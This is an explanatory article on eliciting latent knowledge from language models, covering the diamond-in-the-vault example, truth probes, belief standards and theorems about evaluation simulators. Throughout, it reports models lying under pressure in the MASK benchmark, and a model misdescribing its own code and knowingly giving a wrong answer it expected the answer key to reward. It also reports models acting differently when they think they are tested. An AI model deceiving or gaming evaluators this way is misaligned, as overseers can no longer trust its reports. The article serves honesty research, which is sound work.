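# Finding out what a language model believes: training it to report honestly versus reading its internals

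## Why a model's answers may differ from what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has learned about the world, including facts that the people questioning it cannot observe or check. The problem is pressing for language models because people mostly find out what a model knows by asking it, and a model can have the right information and still give a wrong answer. Researchers try to recover the information in two ways. They train models to answer honestly on questions people can check and rely on that honesty carrying over to questions they can't check, or they look for the model's beliefs inside the network instead of relying on its answers. A belief here is a state inside a model that tracks how likely a claim is and helps cause what the model says and does about it.

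### The diamond in the vault

The problem's name and standard example come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. In the example, a vault guards a diamond. It has a camera and many actuators, the moving parts that keep thieves out. The owners can watch the camera feed but do not know how to work the actuators, so they build an AI system to do it. The core of the system is a predictor, a network that takes what the camera shows now and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would then record. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to a human judge.

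People can follow some of these sequences step by step, but others are far too complicated. In one of those, the diamond on the pedestal might be replaced by a convincing fake. The search evaluates sequences by their predicted video, and this one's video looks perfect, so the search would not reject it. Yet the predictor must in some sense have registered the swap, since it could hardly have predicted the footage of a fake without working out that a fake would be there.

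The owners could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on that, partly because a capable enough system may find plans that get past any given set of sensors, and partly because forever adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it is a bad position to be in. They would rather have the owners ask the predictor whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer drew on everything the predictor had worked out, the owners could reject the plan without understanding how the theft was done.

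A predictor outputs video and does not answer questions, so the report adds a reporter. This is an extra set of outputs on the same network that uses what the predictor has computed about the scene to answer questions in words. The developers produce it by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a narrower task. They can only use cases in which people are confident of the right answer, such as recordings of a weak AI running the vault, whose attempts at tampering are obvious. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when nobody can tell what happened.

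### Two reporters that training cannot tell apart

This training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's information into human terms. Suppose the predictor tracks what occupies every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator searches the points for the diamond and picks the description that fits. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video, and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

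Their answers to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" compare as follows.

| What happens | Can people tell? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A skilled thief leaves a perfect fake | No | No | Yes |

Training adjusts a network to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the ones people supplied. Wherever people can tell what happened, the translator and the simulator give identical answers and have the same loss, so training on those cases doesn't favour the translator. Their answers differ only when the theft has fooled everyone, and nobody can label those cases reliably. If the people labelling the videos make a mistake, the simulator can copy it and end up with a lower loss than the translator.

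None of this shows that training would produce the simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translation would come more naturally, because the predictor already has an understanding of the scene. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any proposal for which they can construct a plausible failure, and they construct one for every remedy they suggest. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that no training based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even when the feedback is perfect.

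Friedl and colleagues use the term *evaluation simulator* for any system that gives the answer its evaluator would accept, because the evaluator need not be a person. In one of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and a model learns from the labels. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned either to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's verdict. The difference will show only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. They also specify that "latent" means hidden from whoever is asking, so the model need not have any extra source of information. For example, a drone's operator may receive the same laser measurements as the drone's AI but be unable to interpret them, while the AI can use them to make a good estimate of the shapes and distances of the objects around it.

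### How language models store and express information

A language model is a neural network, a large calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms them and passes the result to the next. The numbers the layers compute while processing a text are the model's *activations*. Activations change with every text, while the model's parameters, the settings that determine the calculation, stay fixed after training.

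Developers usually build such a model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, which produces a pretrained or base model. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. Either stage can make a model's answers differ from what it knows. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a short statement of the problem by the research group EleutherAI, points out that people often write things that are false, so the most likely continuation of a text is not always the true one. Post-training on human ratings rewards whatever the rater approves of, which is exactly what a human simulator would provide.

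Researchers look for information in a model's activations with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property of a text, such as whether a statement is true. They run labelled statements through the model, record the activations at one layer, train the probe on some of the statements and test it on the rest. The probe is often just a weighted sum of the activations. A common measure of its success is AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

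### Truthfulness and honesty

Truthfulness is saying what is true, and honesty is saying what one believes to be true. Suppose a man's watch runs an hour slow and shows two o'clock when it is three. If he tells a stranger that it is two, he is honest, but what he says is false. If he says "three" to make her hurry, he is being dishonest, even though he happens to be right. Friedl and colleagues define the terms more exactly. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of the thing in question, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the system's own model of the world and what it has observed. The distinction predates their paper, and *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) credits it to 2021 work by Evans and colleagues.

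A model can score higher on a test of truthfulness just by learning more facts, without becoming more inclined to say what it believes, so a higher score may not reflect greater honesty.

### Three reasons for a wrong answer

Sometimes the model does not know the answer, and no method of elicitation can help, though the model may still be able to indicate that it does not know. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can estimate whether their own answers are likely to be right.

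Sometimes a model knows the right answer but gives a wrong one. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) found that Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, ranked the right answer first on 17.2% of the questions in one factual dataset, but had it among its top five on 57.9%. This is fairly weak evidence that the model knew the answers, since a model with only a vague idea would also do better with five guesses.

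Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, ran a stricter test on three open models, with about 1,700 questions such as who wrote a given book or who married a given person. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it had not come up. They scored the answers in two ways, using the probabilities the model assigned to its own words and using a probe on its activations. For each method, they counted how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one, a measure closely related to AUC. The probe did better on all three models, by a relative margin that averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for Google's Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

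Nobody was pressing these models to say anything false, so they seem to have failed to retrieve information they had stored. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the researchers had trained the probe on roughly 2,000 other questions of the same kinds with the right answers marked, while the models answered without such help.

Finally, a model may know the answer and say something else. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested 30 models with 1,500 examples. They first gave the model a reason to misstate a fact, for example by asking it to draft a press statement, and then asked about the same fact several times without pressure to see whether it held a consistent belief. They counted an answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the neutral one. Among ten leading models, the share of lies ran from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.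 No charted model was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Cases that were neither honest nor lies were evasions or ones where the model had no consistent belief. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest. Training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

The test treats the answer a model gives without pressure as its belief. A model that gave the same false answer with and without pressure would therefore count as honest but mistaken, even if it knew the answer was false.

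Those models date from early 2025 or before, but the behaviour has persisted. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports quick, tentative tests in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 described its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its own code. The descriptions were good enough that peralice at first suspected the automatic graders of raising false alarms. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a case from the same model's training. Fable 5.2 knew that a published answer was wrong, suspected that the answer key would reward it anyway, and reasoned that an honest answer would score worse. An evaluation simulator makes the same choice whenever the truth and the evaluator's verdict differ. In both cases, Fable 5.2's answers could be checked against its code or a known solution. Dishonesty is harder to detect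 when there is only the answer to go on, because ignorance and poor recall would look the same.

### Two routes to a model's beliefs

In the *generalisation route*, developers train a model to answer honestly on questions that people can check, and rely on that honesty carrying over to questions that nobody can check. They don't need to understand the network's internals, and they get answers in ordinary language. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a recent variant, trains the model under several levels of oversight, from poor to good, and aims to make it answer in use as it would to an ideal evaluator. The danger, as in the vault example, is that the model learns to give answers that evaluators accept and keeps doing so when they can no longer judge those answers.

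In the *interpretability route*, researchers look for a pattern in the model's activations that tracks whether the model takes a claim to be true, and rely on that instead of the model's answer. AI companies already do something similar when they assess new models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools search transcripts of its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge found that the readings connected this to a concrete choice the model made. A model that thinks it is being tested may well not mention it, so internal readings can provide information missing from its answers. However, researchers often can't be sure what a probe has found. It may have picked up what most people say about a subject,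 or information that is present in the activations but doesn't affect what the model does.

How far anyone can trust either route depends on three questions:

- **What does the route assume?** Training for honesty assumes that honest answering is what the model has learned, and that it persists where nobody is checking. Reading the internals assumes that the model's beliefs take a form that a probe can find and tell apart from everything else that goes along with truth.
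- **What causal model does it need?** A causal model is a graph of variables and arrows that says what would change if someone set one variable by hand. Both routes need one that connects the belief to the answer. Without it, a good record on checked questions does not reveal what produced the answers, and an accurate probe does not reveal whether the model uses what the probe detects.
- **Whose beliefs does it recover?** A pretrained model has learned from the writing of countless people and can speak as many different characters, or personas. It may have one set of beliefs behind all of them, or each character may come with its own.

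## What would count as a belief in a language model

The internal feature that a probe uses to separate true statements from false ones may not be a belief. To decide whether it is, researchers need an account of what a belief in a language model would be, and philosophers offer two main kinds. On the representational view, a belief is an internal state that carries information about the world and plays a particular part in producing the system's behavior. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them to it predicts its behavior well, however it works internally.

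Some critics reject both, arguing that a language model only predicts the next word and so doesn't really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses the goal of training with the means a system uses to reach it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants rather than for having true beliefs, yet people track the truth about many things. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

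### Four standards for an internal state

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein would look for beliefs inside the model. Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets or paying them for accurate forecasts. A language model can't collect its winnings, and nobody knows whether it would want them, but researchers can read and change every number in its network, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

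*Accuracy* requires the state to mark claims correctly on subjects where the model ought to know the answers. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe that seemed to have found such a state, using sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but no negated ones such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, added negated sentences, the probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing. Some extra training on other negated sentences did not fix the problem.

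*Coherence* requires the readings to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a statement is rephrased. A state fails if it marks "Seven is larger than two" as true and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" as false. A method that works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author" should also work when "and" joins the two.

*Uniformity* requires the model to mark truth in the same way whatever the subject. A pattern that marks truth in comparisons of numbers but not in statements about where cities are would fail this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein set it partly for practical reasons. A model could track truth in a different way for each subject, but researchers would then have no way to read its beliefs on a new one. They cite some weak evidence that models fall short. Other researchers found that the pattern marking truth in plainly worded statements about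 cities differed from the one in negated statements.

*Use* requires the model to rely on the state when it produces text. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper or an apple. Researchers find the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and set it to false. If the advice gets worse, the model was probably relying on that state. If the model still recommends the umbrella because it will keep the person dry, the state doesn't meet the use requirement. Use is hard to test in general because what a model does with a belief also depends on its goals. True beliefs are as useful to a deceptive model as to a truthful one, even though the two models write different things.

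None of the standards is enough alone. Researchers can only test accuracy on settled claims, and the true ones among these are mostly also easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners. A probe that has learned to detect either property will look accurate, and its readings may well be coherent too. Herrmann and Levinstein hope that the standards together will exclude states that would pass any one of them, but an evaluation simulator might contain a state that meets all four. A state that tracked what the evaluator would accept could cover every subject and be about as coherent as the evaluator's opinions, and the model would use it to choose answers. Accuracy tests would not expose it either, for the same reason that training cannot distinguish the two reporters.

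The first results from applying these standards are fairly encouraging. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) found that large models have internal states that are strongly sensitive to truth, and that pushing the activations along the directions a probe has found reliably changes what the models do. The directions were consistent across subjects when the probes were trained on diverse data, but coherence was only moderate. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal representations rarely followed the laws of probability exactly. People don't follow them exactly either, and modest adjustments would usually have made the models' representations coherent.

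### Judging beliefs by what a system does

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that a probe cannot distinguish believing a claim from merely accepting it. A lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent, and plan her whole case around it, without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she does and has to be reasonably consistent, so a similar state in a model could meet all four standards. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay mostly stable across situations, while acceptance changes with the stakes. Friedman and Duede argue that researchers therefore have to vary the evidence and the stakes, and watch what the model does, to tell which it has.

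*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) roughly defines interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them and is rational. A good explanation is simpler than the alternatives and predicts accurately in a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. People meet this standard, but an apple doesn't, because saying that it wants to reach the ground adds nothing to a prediction based on gravity.

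The philosopher Daniel Dennett is among the view's best-known defenders, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts his version as a working definition. The paper warns that a change of context easily changes what a language model appears to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. When a model's answer changes, its belief may have changed, or it may only be playing a different role.

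The two views can disagree about the same model. If a model acts consistently on a probability but tracks it differently for every subject, an interpretationist would say it has beliefs, but it would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act as separate questions. Interpretationism has a drawback for anyone trying to detect dishonesty, because it infers beliefs from the behaviour that is in doubt. An interpretationist could answer that a liar's behaviour reveals the lie in some situation, for example when the liar has to act on the truth. That may be right, but investigators would still have to find that situation.

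### Chalmers's log of a system's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on both traditions. A proposition is what a sentence claims, such as that it is hot outside, and a propositional attitude is a stance towards it, such as believing it, wanting it or giving it a probability of 0.5. Chalmers argues that researchers need to identify a system's attitudes as well as the concepts active in its network. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition is not enough either, because a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal.

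His long-term aim is *thought logging*, in which a second system records an AI's attitudes as they occur. In his chess example, the log lists the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move. No log could be complete, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every claim q. A log could record only active judgments, which would show up in the activations, and leave out dormant beliefs stored in the parameters.

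Most philosophical theories explain what an internal state is about by what it correlates with (information) or what it causes (use). Information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and use leaves many cases undecided, so philosophers increasingly combine them. No current method comes close to producing a log of a model's thoughts. Researchers have to train a standard probe separately for each proposition, with the right answers supplied, so probes cannot find a belief that nobody thought to look for. Methods that find concepts without labels rarely show how the concepts combine into claims. A model's written reasoning is in whole sentences, but it often misdescribes how the model reached its answer and leaves out much of the process.

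Chalmers's proposal does not require language models to have minds, because he accepts goals and representations in the minimal sense in which a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70.

### One number behind many answers

Interpretationism predicts that if a model has beliefs, its answers to different questions about the same thing should fit together. Researchers can test this without examining the network's internals. Early results were discouraging. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal et al., 2025) found that models often failed even to bet in the direction of their own beliefs, and that accurate and well-calibrated models did too.

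Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, point out that people's bets and stated opinions don't match perfectly either. They treat each answer as a noisy measurement of a belief that nobody observes directly. For each case, such as a patient who may have kidney disease, they assume a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the patient has it. Every answer about that patient depends on *z* and otherwise only on chance. For a yes-or-no decision, where *a* = 1 means yes, the formula is

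logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β logit(*z*)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. Smolin and Wilder estimate α and β separately for each question and require β to be positive, so a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. The model's decision threshold, where it is equally likely to say yes or no, is logit(*z*) = −α/β. If β is 2 and α is 4.4, for example, the threshold is a *z* of about 0.1, and the model would say yes about 18% of the time at *z* = 0.05 and about 84% at *z* = 0.2. With a larger β, the probability of "yes" rises more steeply around the threshold. When the question asks for a numerical probability, the formula has the reports scatter around *z* itself, which ties *z* to the ordinary scale of probability.

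Without these restrictions, the word "belief" would have no content. A single number could record any set of answers, for instance by storing a 1 or a 0 for each question in successive decimal places, and a flexible enough formula could look each one up. A less contrived example is a model that recommends screening patients at middling values of *z* but refuses at low and high ones. Its decisions would be predictable, but they would not be those of someone acting on the chance of disease. Wilder argues in a separate essay that any behaviour counts as rational if we can attribute bizarre enough beliefs and preferences to the agent, so the attribution needs some standard of how a reasonable believer would act.

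*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets out such a standard for agents that roughly maximise expected utility, whatever their preferences. A genuine belief must contain all the agent's information that bears on its decision, so an observer who knows the belief should learn nothing more about the truth from the decision. As the agent's belief in a claim rises, its choices must also shift towards actions that do better when the claim is true. Yamin and colleagues compared stated probabilities with decisions in four medical diagnosis tasks. In all 16 combinations of task and model, the decision contained information about the diagnosis that the stated probability lacked, so the models had relevant information that they did not report. The gap was small for the better models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting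 the diagnosis by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

### Three domains and sixteen questions

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. One domain was the party game Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves.

| Domain | What the model sees | What it has to judge | Main decision |
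|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | A patient's details from a US health survey | Whether the patient has chronic kidney disease | Whether to screen the patient |
| Werewolf | A game so far, as one player saw it | Whether another player is a werewolf | Whether to vote that player out |
| Social science | Two versions of a survey experiment | Whether version A gets the higher average response | Which version to test next |

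They asked 16 questions about every case. Three asked for the likelihood, as a numerical probability, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges. One asked for the main decision. The other 12 asked for decisions under an explicit rule, at four thresholds from 5% to 33.3%, each worded in three ways. At the 10% threshold, one prompt said to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10%. Another said that missing a case was nine times as bad as a needless screening, and a third offered a bet that won nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. Anyone maximising expected value would make the same decision under all three.

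Smolin and Wilder estimated the formulas on some of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions alone and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which for yes-or-no answers is the same as AUC. Predictions for the most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95 and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Scores broadly rose with general capability and were far lower for weaker models. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or allowing more flexible curves, barely changed the predictions, so a single number seems to be enough.

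Smolin and Wilder also ran a harder test, predicting kinds of answers they had left out of the fitting. They replaced the separate formulas for the 12 rule-based decisions with one that used the same α and β for all of them and depended only on how far *z* was from the threshold in the instructions. They fitted it on two wordings and predicted the third, fitted it on two domains and predicted the third, and then combined the two tests. For the most capable models, AUC stayed close to 1, and the predictions still accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation. The predictions for weaker models were much less accurate than before. This test gives better evidence of belief than the main result, because an ordinary statistical predictor would need examples of the answers it had to predict.

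### Can one simply ask?

Asking sixteen questions to find out one belief is laborious. For the best models, the numerical probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive performance above chance that all the other answers together provided. It was much less predictive for weak models. This gives some support to tests that take what a model says without pressure as its belief, such as the lying benchmark by Ren and colleagues, at least for capable models.

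Weaker models also failed to apply the thresholds in their instructions, and how they failed depended on the wording. For example, many needed a higher *z* to say yes when the decision was a bet. These effects had largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models still have degrees of belief, because their answers rise and fall with *z* in all three wordings, but may not hold them as probabilities. A model that calls an event 60% likely and then turns down a favourable bet on it might therefore have a belief but be bad at converting it into numbers.

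### The model or the conversation

All copies of a model share the same parameters, but each conversation contains different text. Smolin and Wilder call the model together with a particular text an *instance*, and they tested whether a belief belongs to the model or to the instance. In each domain, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each of 30 cases five times, without committing to a number. They then drew five separate estimates of the probability from each piece of reasoning, which gave 750 estimates per model in each domain.

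Estimates of the same case were more alike when they followed the same reasoning, and differences in reasoning accounted for roughly half the variation between them. This figure leaves out differences between cases, on which the instances may largely agree, so it does not mean that half of a belief is specific to the instance.

In a second experiment, they sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped predict those given after another, but answers from the same instance were usually better predictors, sometimes by a wide margin. Instances of a model therefore start with similar beliefs, which diverge as they reason, as the beliefs of two people with the same education might. Philosophers disagree about who or what holds the beliefs, and the experiment does not settle this.

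### A consistent liar would pass

Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They studied only one-off decisions about a single yes-or-no fact, in settings where the models had no evident reason to mislead anyone.

A model with a reason to misreport its beliefs could look as coherent as an honest one. Suppose its internal state represents a patient's chance of kidney disease as 40%, but it answers every question as if the chance were 4%. It reports 4%, recommends against screening at the 10% threshold and turns down the matching bet. The method would infer a *z* of about 0.04, and the answers would fit it perfectly. Yamin and colleagues say that their tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated enough agent. Checking whether the model's decisions reveal more about who has the disease than *z* does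 would catch a model that misreports its belief but still acts on it. It would not catch one that also adjusts its decisions, and it requires knowing which patients have the disease.

An evaluation simulator would pass for a similar reason. Its answers about the vault would be as consistent as those of the person it imitates, and *z* would measure that person's estimate of the probability that the diamond is still there.

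## The causal model that connects a belief to an answer

An answer reveals a model's belief only to someone who knows how the model turns beliefs into answers. For example, a model might believe that an event has a 40% chance of happening but consistently report 4%. Its answers alone would not reveal the discrepancy, but someone who knew that the model divided its estimates by ten could recover the 40% exactly.

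### From the world to the answer

The causal model for a single question has five variables:

world → evidence → belief → answer ← reporting rule

Suppose a model is asked whether a patient has kidney disease. The disease affects the patient's test results, which the model reads as evidence. The model forms a belief from that evidence and from what it learned in training. The *reporting rule* covers everything else that shapes the answer: the model's goal, its audience and the persona it is speaking as.

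According to this graph, worse test results in the prompt should strengthen the model's belief that the patient is ill, and change its answer too. A different audience may change the answer but should not affect the belief.

Suppose the model says that the patient is healthy. It believes this if its rule is to say what it believes, but it believes the patient is ill if its rule is to say the opposite. If its rule is to reassure every patient, even someone who knows the rule can't infer its belief from the answer.

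Economists can get people to reveal private beliefs because they know roughly what people want. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding exactly what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues explain that this doesn't carry over to AI training. An auction designer takes the bidders' goals as fixed and actually gives the winner the object, whereas training shapes the model's goals and has to produce honesty that lasts even when it isn't rewarded.

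### Two models that label code

Suppose an engineer grades the labels from the earlier code-checking model on 1,000 training snippets and is right about every one. An honest model and an evaluation simulator would give the same 1,000 labels. Another 100 snippets contain subtle flaws that both models can find but the engineer can't.

| Snippets | Engineer's verdict | Honest model | Evaluation simulator |
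|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in training | Always right | Always right | Always right |
| 100 with subtle flaws | "Correct" | "Faulty" | "Correct" |

Someone who was 70% confident at the start that the model was honest should still be 70% confident after the 1,000 snippets, because both hypotheses predicted every label. A million more snippets of the same kind would not change that. The other 100 would show whether the model was honest, but only to someone who knew about the flaws. The engineer, who doesn't know about them, would mark an honest model wrong on all 100.

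Testers can distinguish the honest model from the simulator by changing only what the engineer sees. They could take 100 snippets with obvious flaws, hide the faulty lines from the engineer but not from the model, and tell the model what they have hidden. The honest model still answers "faulty" because the code is the same, while the simulator switches to "correct" because the engineer would now accept that answer. The testers know which answer is right because they chose the flaws.

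The test has two weaknesses. A simulator would ignore the change and pass if it had only learned to imitate an engineer reading the whole snippet, and it could also pass by working out that the testers were the real evaluators. The second weakness applies to behavioural tests in general. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that when models may respond to signs that they are being tested, good behaviour on a finite set of tests shows only that a model belongs to a class whose members behave alike on those tests. Some members may behave differently elsewhere, and telling them apart requires information beyond their inputs and outputs.

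### Causal influence diagrams

Friedl and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to state the problem. These diagrams add an agent's choices and rewards to a causal graph. Circles are chance variables, which describe the environment. A square is a decision, and a diamond is the utility, the quantity that training rewards. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it chooses.

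The variables with arrows into a given variable are its *parents*. Each chance variable has a probability distribution that depends only on its parents, and the agent supplies the distribution for its decision, which is its *policy*. Multiplying them all together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

Pr(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) = Pr(*v*₁ | parents of *V*₁) × … × Pr(*v*ₙ | parents of *V*ₙ)

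An intervention replaces some of these factors and leaves the rest unchanged, so a causal graph can predict the effects of changes that nobody has yet observed.

In Friedl and colleagues' example, an AI weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine influences the measurements, but no instrument records it. The measurements are *observable* for the agent because they have arrows into its decision, and sunshine is *latent*. The developers see the same measurements, so sunshine is latent for them too. They can't reward an answer for matching something they don't observe, so the diagram can't have an arrow from sunshine to the utility.

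A latent variable can become observable. Astronomers first inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. When Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope in 1846, he in effect added an arrow to the causal model, running from Neptune to his decision.

Now suppose the wind gauge jams and always reads zero. This changes the distribution of the wind measurement but not the wind itself. An agent rewarded for being right about the weather should disregard the gauge and estimate the wind from the other instruments. Friedl and colleagues call an agent *robustly capable* if it chooses the best possible policy after every such change. No real system is that good, so their results about robustly capable agents describe an ideal limit.

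### The true model and the agent's own

Two diagrams turn the earlier definitions of truthfulness and honesty into formulas. One, written *M*\*, describes how the environment really works. The other, *M*ᴬ, describes how the agent takes it to work. If a question asks for the value of a variable *Y*, the answer *y* is truthful when *Y* = *y*. It is honest when, for every other possible value *y*′,

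Prᴬ(*Y* = *y* | what the agent observes) ≥ Prᴬ(*Y* = *y*′ | what the agent observes)

where Prᴬ is the probability according to *M*ᴬ. Only the best guess matters, so the flat statement "It was sunny" is as honest from an agent that is 51% sure as from one that is 99% sure.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. A referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time will occasionally pass on a mistake. He is honest, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. He is also honest, but his model of the world is wrong.

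### When honest answers are true

Theorem 4.1 gives conditions that rule out both kinds of honest mistake. In suitable environments, if the agent is in a position to guess *Y* correctly, its best guess is always right once its capability exceeds a certain level, so its honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

An agent is in a position to guess correctly if its observations always single out one value as the most likely, and that value is almost always the true one. Friedl and colleagues show that this amounts to the true model giving that value a probability of 1. The referee with fallible linesmen does not meet this condition, and neither does anyone else whose evidence leaves doubt.

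The rest of the proof relies on *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which showed that an agent that adapts well to a large set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Richens and Everitt measure performance by *regret*, which is how much less expected reward the agent gets than the best policy would. To recover the agent's model, they apply random mixtures of interventions and find the proportions at which its best decision switches. These switching points depend on the probabilities in the environment, so enough of them determine both the arrows and the probabilities in the causal model. When regret is small, the errors in the recovered model shrink in proportion to it, and when regret is zero, there are no errors.

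An agent with low enough regret therefore gives the true value of *Y* a probability close to 1. Once that probability is above one half, no other value can be as probable, so the agent's best guess is correct.

The theorem inherits some restrictions from Richens and Everitt. It holds for almost all environments, and only where the best policy depends on the environment. The agent's decision must also not affect anything else that influences its reward. This last condition fits a system whose answers are only graded, but not one whose advice changes what happens next.

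Rewarding true answers encourages honesty even in agents below the threshold, as long as the evaluator can reliably tell which answers are true. If video review checks every call and the referee earns a bonus for each one he gets right, he should always call what he thinks most likely.

### Mistakes that an agent can learn

Developers can only reward an answer for matching the evaluator's verdict. Under Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and is therefore dishonest.

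A mistake is *learnable* if the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose the engineer always misses a certain kind of memory bug, and 10 of the 1,000 training snippets contain one. An honest model would match 990 of the engineer's labels, while a simulator would match all 1,000. A robustly capable agent earns the most reward it can, so it must call those 10 snippets correct even though, by the earlier theorem, it knows they are faulty.

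Random labeling errors don't cause this problem. If the engineer mislabels a random 5% of snippets, the correct label is still the most likely one for each snippet, so answering honestly is still the best policy.

Christiano and colleagues had made the same point informally, and the theorem makes it precise for agents that fully optimise their reward. Real training stops well short of full optimisation, so a network might learn to answer honestly even though this scores slightly lower, particularly if the evaluator's mistakes are rare or hard to predict. But the theorem does mean that training harder on flawed labels could make a model less honest.

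### Why perfect feedback is not enough

Better labels remove that incentive but don't guarantee an honest agent. Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes under the training conditions but would make some under others. In that case, a training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

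The proof compares a goal that rewards the agent for giving the answer most likely to be true with one that rewards it for matching the evaluator. As long as the evaluator is always right, the same policies are best for both goals. An agent that always tries to match the evaluator therefore gets a perfect score in training, and training may produce such an agent. When it meets a question that the evaluator would get wrong, it gives the wrong answer. Researchers call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains capable in new conditions but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training.

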